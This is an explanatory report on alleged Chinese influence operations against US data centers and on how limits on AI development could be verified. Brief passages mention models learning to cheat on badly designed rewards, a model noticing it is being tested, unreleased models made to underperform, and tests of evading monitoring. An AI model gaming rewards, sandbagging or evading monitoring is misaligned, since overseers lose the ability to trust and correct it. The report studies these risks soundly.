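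Local governments had responded with more than 500 moratoriums by August, according to The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*. That month, Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, froze data center construction in the state.

### The "Data Center Bandwagon" operation

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 10, 2026) described a campaign, which the company named "Data Center Bandwagon", by a group of ChatGPT accounts it had banned. The users wrote their prompts in simplified Chinese and hid their location, because OpenAI does not allow access from China. OpenAI thinks they were probably the social media team of a private Chinese technology company working for provincial-level government clients.

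Their main subject was the price of electricity. Some American grid operators hold *capacity auctions*, in which they pay power plants to promise to be available when demand peaks. Households pay part of the cost through their bills. In the 2027/2028 auction held by PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, the price reached its cap of $333.44 per megawatt per day. At that price, 1,000 megawatts of capacity costs about $122 million a year.

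The users asked ChatGPT for comic strips about auction prices, based on a newspaper's reporting, and for short comments saying that ordinary families were paying for AI. Fake accounts then posted these on X, with links to real news stories.

The operators posed as Americans from various backgrounds. Data centers were only part of their work. For another assignment, aimed at Chinese speakers abroad, they invented immigrant students, mothers, clerks and investors living in the United States. They also asked ChatGPT to write insults against a Chinese dissident, but it refused.

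The team asked ChatGPT to edit reports in which its members discussed building believable Facebook personas, buying advertisements and keeping backup accounts. But OpenAI found no meaningful spread beyond the operation's own accounts. Ben Nimmo, who leads such investigations at the company, told reporters that the operation had tried to interfere in a debate that "existed already", and that he saw no sign it had succeeded.

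OpenAI banned a second group of accounts, whose users made cartoons attacking American tariffs and technology policy. They asked for pictures of President Trump but none of Xi Jinping. Related accounts on X falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. The prompts contained terms typical of China's police system, but OpenAI could not tell which institution the users worked for.

### What X and Graphika found

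In late August, X announced that it had found a "bot farm" of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. About 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy. X did not disclose how many people had seen the posts or what the other accounts were doing.

Darren Linvill, who studies online influence campaigns at Clemson University, searched an archive of suspended accounts for "capacityauction", an obscure hashtag that appeared in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January, and identified at least 59 accounts that had received no engagement. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," he said. A search for one hashtag would not find every post in the campaign. Linvill also recognized some of the posts from OpenAI's report and considered the two cases clearly connected, so X's announcement partly covered a campaign that OpenAI had already reported.

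Graphika identified 119 fake accounts on ten platforms that posted AI-generated messages about AI, data centers and the US-China technology contest, according to *China-Linked Bot Farm Spread Anti-Data Center Content, X And OpenAI Find* (2026). Graphika tied the accounts to Spamouflage, a long-running network that researchers link to the Chinese state. Some of these accounts may also belong to the campaign that OpenAI and X found, so adding the three counts together could count some accounts more than once.

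These accounts were a tiny part of the argument over data centers. In June, Graphika analyst Dina Sadek said Americans were leading the online conversation, according to WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*.

### Who ordered the posts, and why

Each investigator worked from different evidence, which limits what it could conclude.

| Investigator | Main evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
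|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Prompts and uploaded documents | What the users wanted and, with luck, who their clients were | Whether a client asked for posts about data centers, or what the team did without ChatGPT |
| X | Internet addresses, login patterns and devices | That accounts are connected or run from the same place | Who paid the operators, or what they did elsewhere |
| Graphika | Public posts on many platforms | That accounts behave like a known network | Private logins, payments or orders |

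Renée DiResta, who studied such networks for years at Stanford University, explains in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that technical signals may convince a platform that a network operates from China without showing that the Chinese government directs it.

Behavior can be even harder to interpret. Graphika's *The #Americans* (2026) linked accounts posing as American voters to China partly through punctuation typical of a Chinese-language keyboard. The punctuation is evidence of who typed the posts, but not of who paid for them. In *Pundit by Prompt*, Sadek and Turner (2026) found more than 300 accounts and channels with AI-generated presenters or impersonations, some pushing pro-China views. They couldn't identify the operators and thought some might only want advertising money. Profit may also explain a group of Facebook pages, often with administrators in Bangladesh,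 that published fake images of protests against data centers.

OpenAI's evidence on intent is the best available, because it includes the operators' own instructions and work reports. It shows that the operators deliberately deceived Americans about who they were and tried to turn Americans against data centers, but not that leaders in Beijing ordered a campaign to slow American AI. A provincial office might have paid for criticism of the United States in general and let the contractor choose a popular subject. ChinaTalk's *Blaming China for Datacenter NIMBYism Is Cope* suggests that OpenAI had caught "one of the laziest subcontractors in the business".

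There is a precedent for a more strategic motive. In 2022, Spamouflage accounts attacked the Australian company Lynas over a rare earth processing plant it planned to build in Texas, then a Canadian and an American company after they announced new projects. Researchers at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute and the security company Mandiant concluded that the accounts aimed to damage competitors to China's rare earth industry. OpenAI sees a parallel, since the attacks on its reputation followed a Party meeting that made AI a higher industrial priority. The timing fits, but a serious trade dispute in the same autumn as the meeting could also explain the posts.

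### The claim that China funds the opposition

In May, a few weeks before OpenAI's report, the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a nonprofit that mainly promotes cryptocurrency, made a much larger accusation in a report of its own. Its author, Sam Lyman, had been chief speechwriter to Treasury Secretary Bessent. Lyman described three channels of foreign influence on the campaign against American AI: Chinese state media, foreign billionaires and left-wing American groups with alleged Chinese backing.

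The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Anatomy of a Psy-op*, an online summary of this report and a sequel, says that Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman living in Shanghai, gave $278 million to six American nonprofits from 2017 to 2023, and that foreign charities gave more than $2 billion to American advocacy groups. The sequel lists 21 campaigns against data centers by the Party for Socialism and Liberation, a small American party, and credits them with results including ten moratoriums.

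But Singham's grants in that total came before the present backlash and went to groups with many other causes. The report also counts Swiss and British billionaires among the foreign donors, and their donations are not evidence of Chinese control. Even if the party deserved all the credit for its ten moratoriums, local governments had passed hundreds of others. Masley, who reviewed the main reports and is skeptical of them, accepts that groups in Singham's network, along with many angry residents, may have helped block a project in one or two places.

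Evidence from state media is also weak. Chinese outlets published stories about American data centers raising electricity costs, but so did Reuters and The New York Times. The security company Alethea found Chinese, Russian and Iranian media and accounts amplifying opposition to data centers. In *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, Richards (2026) points out that nearly all of Alethea's examples repeated or repackaged work by American journalists and researchers. Alethea told Richards that it had not tried to measure the effect of the amplification.

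Lyman's report quickly reached Congress. In early June, Representative Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, asked the FBI and two White House advisers for a briefing on foreign influence. Scott (2026) reports in *House Republicans Claim China Is Funding Grassroots Opposition To U.S. Data Centers* that the committee's Republicans claimed "strong evidence" that campaigns linked to China were partly fueling the opposition. On June 10, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate a network of foreign actors "led by the Chinese Communist Party", though he acknowledged that Americans had valid concerns about energy costs and natural resources. In July, Representative Lance Gooden (2026) sent the department another letter, based largely on the reports by Lyman and OpenAI.

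These letters asked officials to look for evidence but contained little themselves. Neither the FBI nor the Justice Department appears to have published any findings by early December 2026.

### O'Leary's accusations in Utah

Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor and television personality, made the most specific accusations. He was developing Stratos, a 40,000-acre data center project in Utah that faced strong local protests. After county officials approved it in May, he said his staff had traced internet addresses and found "two cells" working for the Chinese government. He named a nonprofit, Alliance for a Better Utah, and a political consultancy, Elevate Strategies.

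Both denied it. Gabi Finlayson, a partner at Elevate, said nobody paid the firm to make content, "let alone any foreign government". An Alliance spokesperson said O'Leary had claimed that millions of dollars were reaching the group from the Chinese Communist Party. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* reported that the group's tax filings showed revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, similar to other years in the past decade. O'Leary later said he had "no evidence" for his statements, and he now faces a defamation lawsuit.

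Linvill looked for a coordinated Chinese effort against data centers and told the same reporters, "We haven't found much." He found that Chinese state media focused more on promoting China's own data centers. He couldn't rule out secret payments to influencers, but he thought China had no need to make them, because the critics he saw were real people with real opinions.

### Accusers with money in data centers

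O'Leary stood to profit from Stratos. Elon Musk owns X and has AI businesses that depend on data centers. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) reports that AI industry groups made similar accusations in June. Guthrie and Cotton had a political reason to raise the issue, since fear of China is also useful in arguing against regulation.

OpenAI also has an interest in the matter, because it needs enormous data centers and some of the accounts attacked it directly. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, advises taking such research "with a pinch of salt". OpenAI's finding that the operation failed is more credible because a company that wanted to discredit its critics would have preferred to report that the campaign had worked. Its identification of the operators deserves more caution, since outsiders can't inspect the prompts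 and documents behind it.

### The effect on public opinion

The covert posts probably had almost no effect. The ones Linvill recovered all dated from January, and opposition in the Pennsylvania surveys rose by 12 points between late winter and August. Abbott said he acted because of what Texans told him. He said China was trying to influence the debate but had nothing to do with his decision.

Operations of this kind also commonly fail. DiResta and her colleagues examined six networks, three linked to China and three to Iran, that targeted the 2022 American elections. Of the networks' 705,864 tweets, 84 percent received no likes. Linvill said in October that Spamouflage was "famously bad at mimicking real Americans" but more effective at harassing Chinese people abroad (Tang 2026, *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X*).

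A better-run campaign might have more effect, for example by paying popular influencers or taking over accounts that already have an audience. Graphika thinks a Philippine culture account with more than 200,000 followers may have been taken over. So it makes sense to remove fake accounts early, even when nobody is reading them.

### Calling critics foreign agents

Exaggerating an operation can give it an audience it did not reach on its own. X's announcement, which included screenshots of the posts, received 3.2 million views. DiResta warns that politicians were already inflating 200 accounts to 200,000, and compares this to how some on the left blamed "Russian bots" after the 2016 election.

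The accusation also harms people who have nothing to do with China. Local groups have to defend their loyalty when they would rather discuss water or electricity bills, and officials get an excuse not to listen. Bethany Allen, an expert on Chinese influence quoted by ChinaTalk, compares Lyman's report to Beijing's portrayal of Hong Kong's pro-democracy protesters as American stooges.

Discussion of AI safety can attract the same suspicion. Lyman told WIRED he began his research after Senator Bernie Sanders held a public conversation in April about international cooperation on AI with four experts, two of them Chinese. Lyman called the event "such an obvious psyop" (psychological operation). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution pointed out that American and Chinese officials and experts had held high-level talks on other pressing issues. If Americans treat such meetings as evidence of a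 plot, they will find it harder to learn which limits China might accept.

Developers may also misjudge what would win over their opponents. ChinaTalk quotes a calculation by the technology writer Ben Thompson about a data center proposed near the village of DeForest, Wisconsin. Paying each of the village's roughly 11,500 residents $10,000 a year would take 3.8 percent of the site's expected revenue. Some residents might still refuse, but a developer has little reason to make the offer if it thinks its opponents work for Beijing.

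## Whether limits on AI development could be checked

An agreement to slow AI could limit how many chips a country has, how much computation goes into training one model, what finished models can do, or how much companies use AI to build its successors. Chips would be the easiest to inspect because they fill large buildings and use a lot of electricity. Inspectors would need to catch only enough violations to make cheating not worth the risk.

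*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes three complementary approaches to verification. The Safe AI Forum published the paper on November 24, and its authors include American and Chinese researchers. Broadly, infrastructure-based verification monitors chips, power and networks. Oversight-based verification relies on people with access, such as inspectors and auditors, and proof-based verification relies on technical evidence that is hard to fake. Shih and colleagues note that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

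### Watching buildings, power and chips

The largest data centers are nearly impossible to hide. Epoch AI's *Data centers*, a public database, lists Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest by power, at 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, has the most computing power, equal to about 1.1 million H100s, the 2022 Nvidia chips that researchers use as a unit. Epoch AI works out these figures from satellite images, building permits and company disclosures, according to its *Methodology*. An intelligence agency has better satellites, but for sites in China it would have fewer permits and disclosures to compare with the images.

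Satellites can't show what the chips inside a building are doing. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch AI may not know who uses a site even after analyzing the building perfectly. Epoch AI also thinks data centers below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing power.

A limit on chips would need an inventory. Few factories can make advanced chips, so the count could start there. Owners would report where each chip is, and inspectors would visit random sites to compare serial numbers with the list. Existing chips would be harder to count, because smugglers have already taken an unknown number to China and the buyers would have to admit having them. Small errors would also matter. If a country owns 2 million chips and its records are off by 1 percent, 20,000 chips could be unaccounted for.

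### How large a secret project could be

A government could hide those 20,000 chips inside a large industrial site, such as a steel mill, where they would use a small part of the site's electricity. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) assumes that a site can conceal chips that draw up to a fifth of its average load. The 20,000 chips need about 30 megawatts, so the site's average load would have to be at least 150 megawatts.

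The government could also split the chips into smaller groups. Each group would be harder to notice, but inspectors would have more of them to find. Suppose 500 sites are large enough to hide a group. If only one site holds a group, inspectors have to visit 250 sites for an even chance of finding it. If ten sites do, about 34 visits give an even chance of finding at least one. But smaller groups fit into smaller sites. If 5,000 sites could each hide one of the ten groups, inspectors would need about 335 visits for the same chance.

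*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that open research can detect a secret facility with about 10,000 H100s. That figure comes from a single analysis and isn't a lower limit, so investigators might find smaller sites. But researchers have done little work on how a determined government could conceal a facility.

The table shows how long hidden chips would take to complete training runs of different sizes. It assumes each H100 does 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its rated speed, and uses 1.5 kilowatts including cooling.

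| Hidden H100s | Power | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15 MW | 79 years | 8 years | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | 8 years | 9.5 months | 1 month |
| 10,000 | 15 MW | 9.5 months | 1 month | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 150 MW | 1 month | 3 days | 7 hours |

A project with 10,000 chips, roughly the size that the published analysis could detect, could finish a run of 10^26 operations in less than a year. This estimate leaves out failed runs and experiments, which would make a real project slower.

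Some people worry that chips could be hidden where power companies and satellites wouldn't detect them, such as on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) looks at whether heat, noise or visual searches would reveal chips there. It notes that nobody has established whether underwater sites could work at the scale needed to train a frontier model.

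### Inspectors and insiders

Oversight is the most familiar of the three approaches, since governments already inspect banks, drug factories and nuclear plants. It also depends most on the inspected country's cooperation. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that American, European and Chinese rules make AI developers report on their own systems, and that self-reporting can't replace outside checks.

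Shih and colleagues use past cooperation between China and the United States to explore what AI verification could and couldn't do. Accounting offers one encouraging precedent. China long refused to let an American regulator inspect the Chinese firms that audited companies listed in New York, partly on the grounds that their papers might contain state secrets. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would have removed such companies from American stock exchanges. Beijing agreed to inspections in August 2022, and after working in Hong Kong that autumn, the regulator said it had received full access for the first time. The inspectors wanted a narrow kind of information, and China faced a definite penalty for refusing.

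Cooperation between nuclear weapons laboratories is a less encouraging precedent. In the 1990s, American and Chinese laboratories worked together on tracking nuclear material, as an arms agreement would require, and held a joint demonstration in Beijing in 1998. Fear of spying ended the program after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs.

Insiders can reveal what inspectors miss, as Vladimir Pasechnik did when he exposed the Soviet germ weapons program. Researchers' silence can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. Intelligence agencies could likewise watch for AI researchers who stop publishing, though leading laboratories now publish so little that silence is a weaker clue. If AI takes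 over more of the research, a secret project will also need fewer people who might talk.

### Proving what the chips computed

A treaty that caps training runs has to distinguish a forbidden run from ordinary use of the same chips. One way to do this is to keep records that inspectors can test:

1. Devices in the data center record short digital fingerprints of what the chips are working on.
2. The company keeps a full log of its training, including copies of the model at regular intervals.
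3. Inspectors pick parts of the log at random and repeat the computation.
4. If the results match the log, and the log matches the fingerprints, the company probably described its work honestly.

Inspectors would have to repeat only a small part of the work recorded in a log. If 1 percent of the log's entries are false, checking 300 random entries gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false entry.

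*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, describes a scheme that would need purpose-built verification hardware in data centers and a separate data center that both countries had verified. The shared center would run computations on private data without revealing it, which could let the United States and China check each other's training logs without taking copies home. But engineers have yet to build or test much of the necessary equipment.

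*Confidential computing* is more mature. The chip protects data while processing it and can issue a signed statement of which program it ran. Lawfare argues that this is probably good enough to start with, and that the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have piloted an approach that companies could use at scale now.

Confidential computing would be harder to use for policing governments than companies, because governments can take their own servers apart. In 2025, academic researchers used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract the secret keys that some of these systems use to sign statements about what software they are running. A treaty would need tamper-resistant hardware or regular physical inspections, and probably both.

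Records also don't cover chips that a country hasn't declared, so even perfect logs from every known data center wouldn't rule out a secret one.

### When smaller training runs are enough

A cap on training computation works only if a more capable model needs more computation. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave reasons to doubt this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He reported that better methods had driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, often far fewer. Kaplan thinks a company might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that figure in a single training run.

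California and New York use a threshold of 10^26 training operations to decide which models their AI safety laws cover. A treaty with the same threshold would have missed much of the year's progress.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another user of the same forum, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" models doesn't mean all of them, and that Anthropic's strongest, the Mythos and Fable models, may have used more. That narrows the problem, but a rival could still do a great deal with a model slightly below the best.

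The second stage of training makes a cap even less reliable. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and its successor o1, which received extra training in reasoning and could spend longer on each question. With a small amount of extra computation, the score on a set of hard science questions rose from 48 percent for GPT-4o to 77 percent for o1. Much of this training consists of a model producing answers, so from outside it can look like a company serving its customers.

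A treaty could set a much lower cap. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. But as the table shows, 100 hidden H100s could complete a run of that size in under ten months. The cluster would use about as much electricity as 125 American homes, and satellites would not find it.

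Limiting the total number of chips might work better. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because laboratories need it for experiments, producing training data and the second stage of training. A country with few chips would discover better methods more slowly, even if each final run were small. But a country could still do its experiments openly, within the rules, and hide only the final run.

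### Limiting how well a model predicts text

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure in November. In the first stage of training, called *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next piece of text. Its *perplexity* is a number that shows how uncertain those predictions are. If the model always gives the correct next word a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, and if it always gives one quarter, its perplexity is 4. Researchers usually report the logarithm of this number, called the *loss*, which is lower when the predictions are better.

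*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that progress on perplexity, a measure calculated from a model's loss, is the key to understanding progress in AI. Under its proposal, laboratories would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would promise not to pass each limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models. These limits would account for improvements in pretraining methods, which a cap on computation would miss. A laboratory can also measure loss before the second stage of training, which gives a model some of its most dangerous abilities.

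Kaplan considers loss a good research tool but a poor basis for a limit, partly because it misses everything a model learns in the second stage of training. ifeng (凤凰网) reports figures from Kaplan's post for several OpenAI models. The capability score combines many tests, and a higher score is better.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
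| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against losses below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to manipulate. A laboratory could change how it ends pretraining, or train the model partly on a different task, so that the loss looks worse but the finished model is just as good. Customers never see the loss, so the company would lose almost nothing by doing this. Making the finished model look weak would hurt the company more, because it would have to either sell a worse product or lie about a better one. That argument doesn't apply to a secret government project, which has no customers.

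Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would push laboratories to do more of the second stage of training, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat. In Anthropic's tests of four recent models, those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary because the best-behaved model was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested. The two companies compete and have different strengths, so each has some commercial interest in which measure everyone adopts.

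A limit on loss might still slow AI development. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared published models whose pretraining was equally good and found that they improved about half as fast as the best published models overall. Ivanov doubts that the same can be assumed of the leading laboratories, but if it is true of them, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Comparing laboratories would also be difficult. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that scores depend on each company's data and on how it divides text into pieces. American and Chinese negotiators would therefore have to agree on common test material and how to score it.

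Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of finished models, including tests of whether they can evade monitoring. Embedded evaluators could run these tests on a company's unreleased models.

### Limiting AI that builds AI

Kaplan also wants laboratories to track how much AI speeds up their own research and how often people are involved. Evaluators inside a company could read the models' work records, interview staff and check whether the company had observed a waiting period before using a new model for research.

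A rule limiting the use of AI to build better AI would be very hard to enforce against a government that meant to cheat. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Officials could show inspectors an idle model while a copy worked in another building. Even in a declared data center, a model improving its successor may look like one writing other software. A limit on chips would help, because running many AI models as researchers takes many chips.

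### What inspectors would learn

Better inspections give away more sensitive information, as Coe and Vaynman found for other weapons. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies their argument to AI. To confirm that a training run stayed below a cap, an inspector might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers would also show how a laboratory works and how quickly the country could mobilize its computers in a crisis. Even a series of harmless-looking reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, particularly once AI helps to analyze the reports.

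American officials could also use a full inventory of China's advanced chips to work out which smuggling routes had succeeded and close them. China would probably want the United States to promise not to use the inventory this way, but would have little reason to believe such a promise.

Daley's main remedy is *filterability*, which means designing a check to give inspectors the answer without revealing secrets. For example, equipment could report only whether a run exceeded the cap, and the inspected country could examine everything that left the building. American and Russian missile inspectors similarly used neutron detectors to confirm that an object was not a nuclear weapon without learning much else about it. Limits on how long inspectors keep their data would also help. Some Chinese experts favor this kind of approach. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua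 University, Dong notes that cryptography can prove that something happened without revealing a model's data or inner workings.

Daley doubts that such methods are ready for use against another state, and no filter can stop a spy agency from combining the results with what it already knows. Even with better equipment, governments would still have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. In 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to enforce a ban on all nuclear tests and the United States asked for seven, and both numbers were political judgments. An opponent of an AI treaty could likewise treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that the treaty is worthless, which would work much like Nogee's joker.

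### Which limits inspectors could check

Without reading a data center's emails, an inspector can see that the building exists and uses as much power as a city. Inspectors can't supervise every use of a model, as Dodge and Hochberg, who think inspection is impossible, correctly point out. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can also audit limits on how companies develop and release frontier models.

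Several imperfect checks together can also be as effective as one good check. If satellites, chip records and informants each had a 30 percent chance of exposing a project, and the chances were independent, there would be a 66 percent chance that at least one exposed it. In practice the chances are not independent and the combined chance is lower, because a government careful enough to fool satellites will probably watch its staff closely too.

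| Limit | Outlook | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| New data centers of several hundred megawatts | Checkable now | Satellites can see them and they need a lot of power |
| Abilities of models on public sale | Checkable now | Outsiders can run their own tests |
| Sales of new advanced chips | Checkable with access to factories | Few factories make them |
| Training runs on declared chips | Needs research | Nobody has tested the recording equipment against a hostile state |
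| Hidden sites of around 10,000 chips | Needs research | Researchers know little about deliberate concealment |
| Abilities of unreleased models | Needs research | A laboratory could hide a model or make it underperform |
| Use of AI to build AI | Doubtful without insiders | It resembles other programming, and models are easy to copy |
| Training runs of 10^24 operations | Not checkable if hidden | A hundred chips are enough |
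| New ideas for training models | Not checkable | They can come from small experiments |

Research could make some of these limits easier to check. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of checking AI chips would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors managed. This preparation includes developing affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets and setting up a partial inspection system that governments could expand quickly once they wanted to. Nuclear negotiators had longer to prepare. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods later used in the 1996 test ban treaty.

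For now, the limits that are easiest to check are also the hardest for China to accept. Satellites could be used to verify a freeze on large data centers quite well, but a freeze would preserve the American lead in computing power. China would lose less under a ceiling on what models can do, but inspectors can't yet reliably measure a model's abilities if the laboratory wants to hide them.
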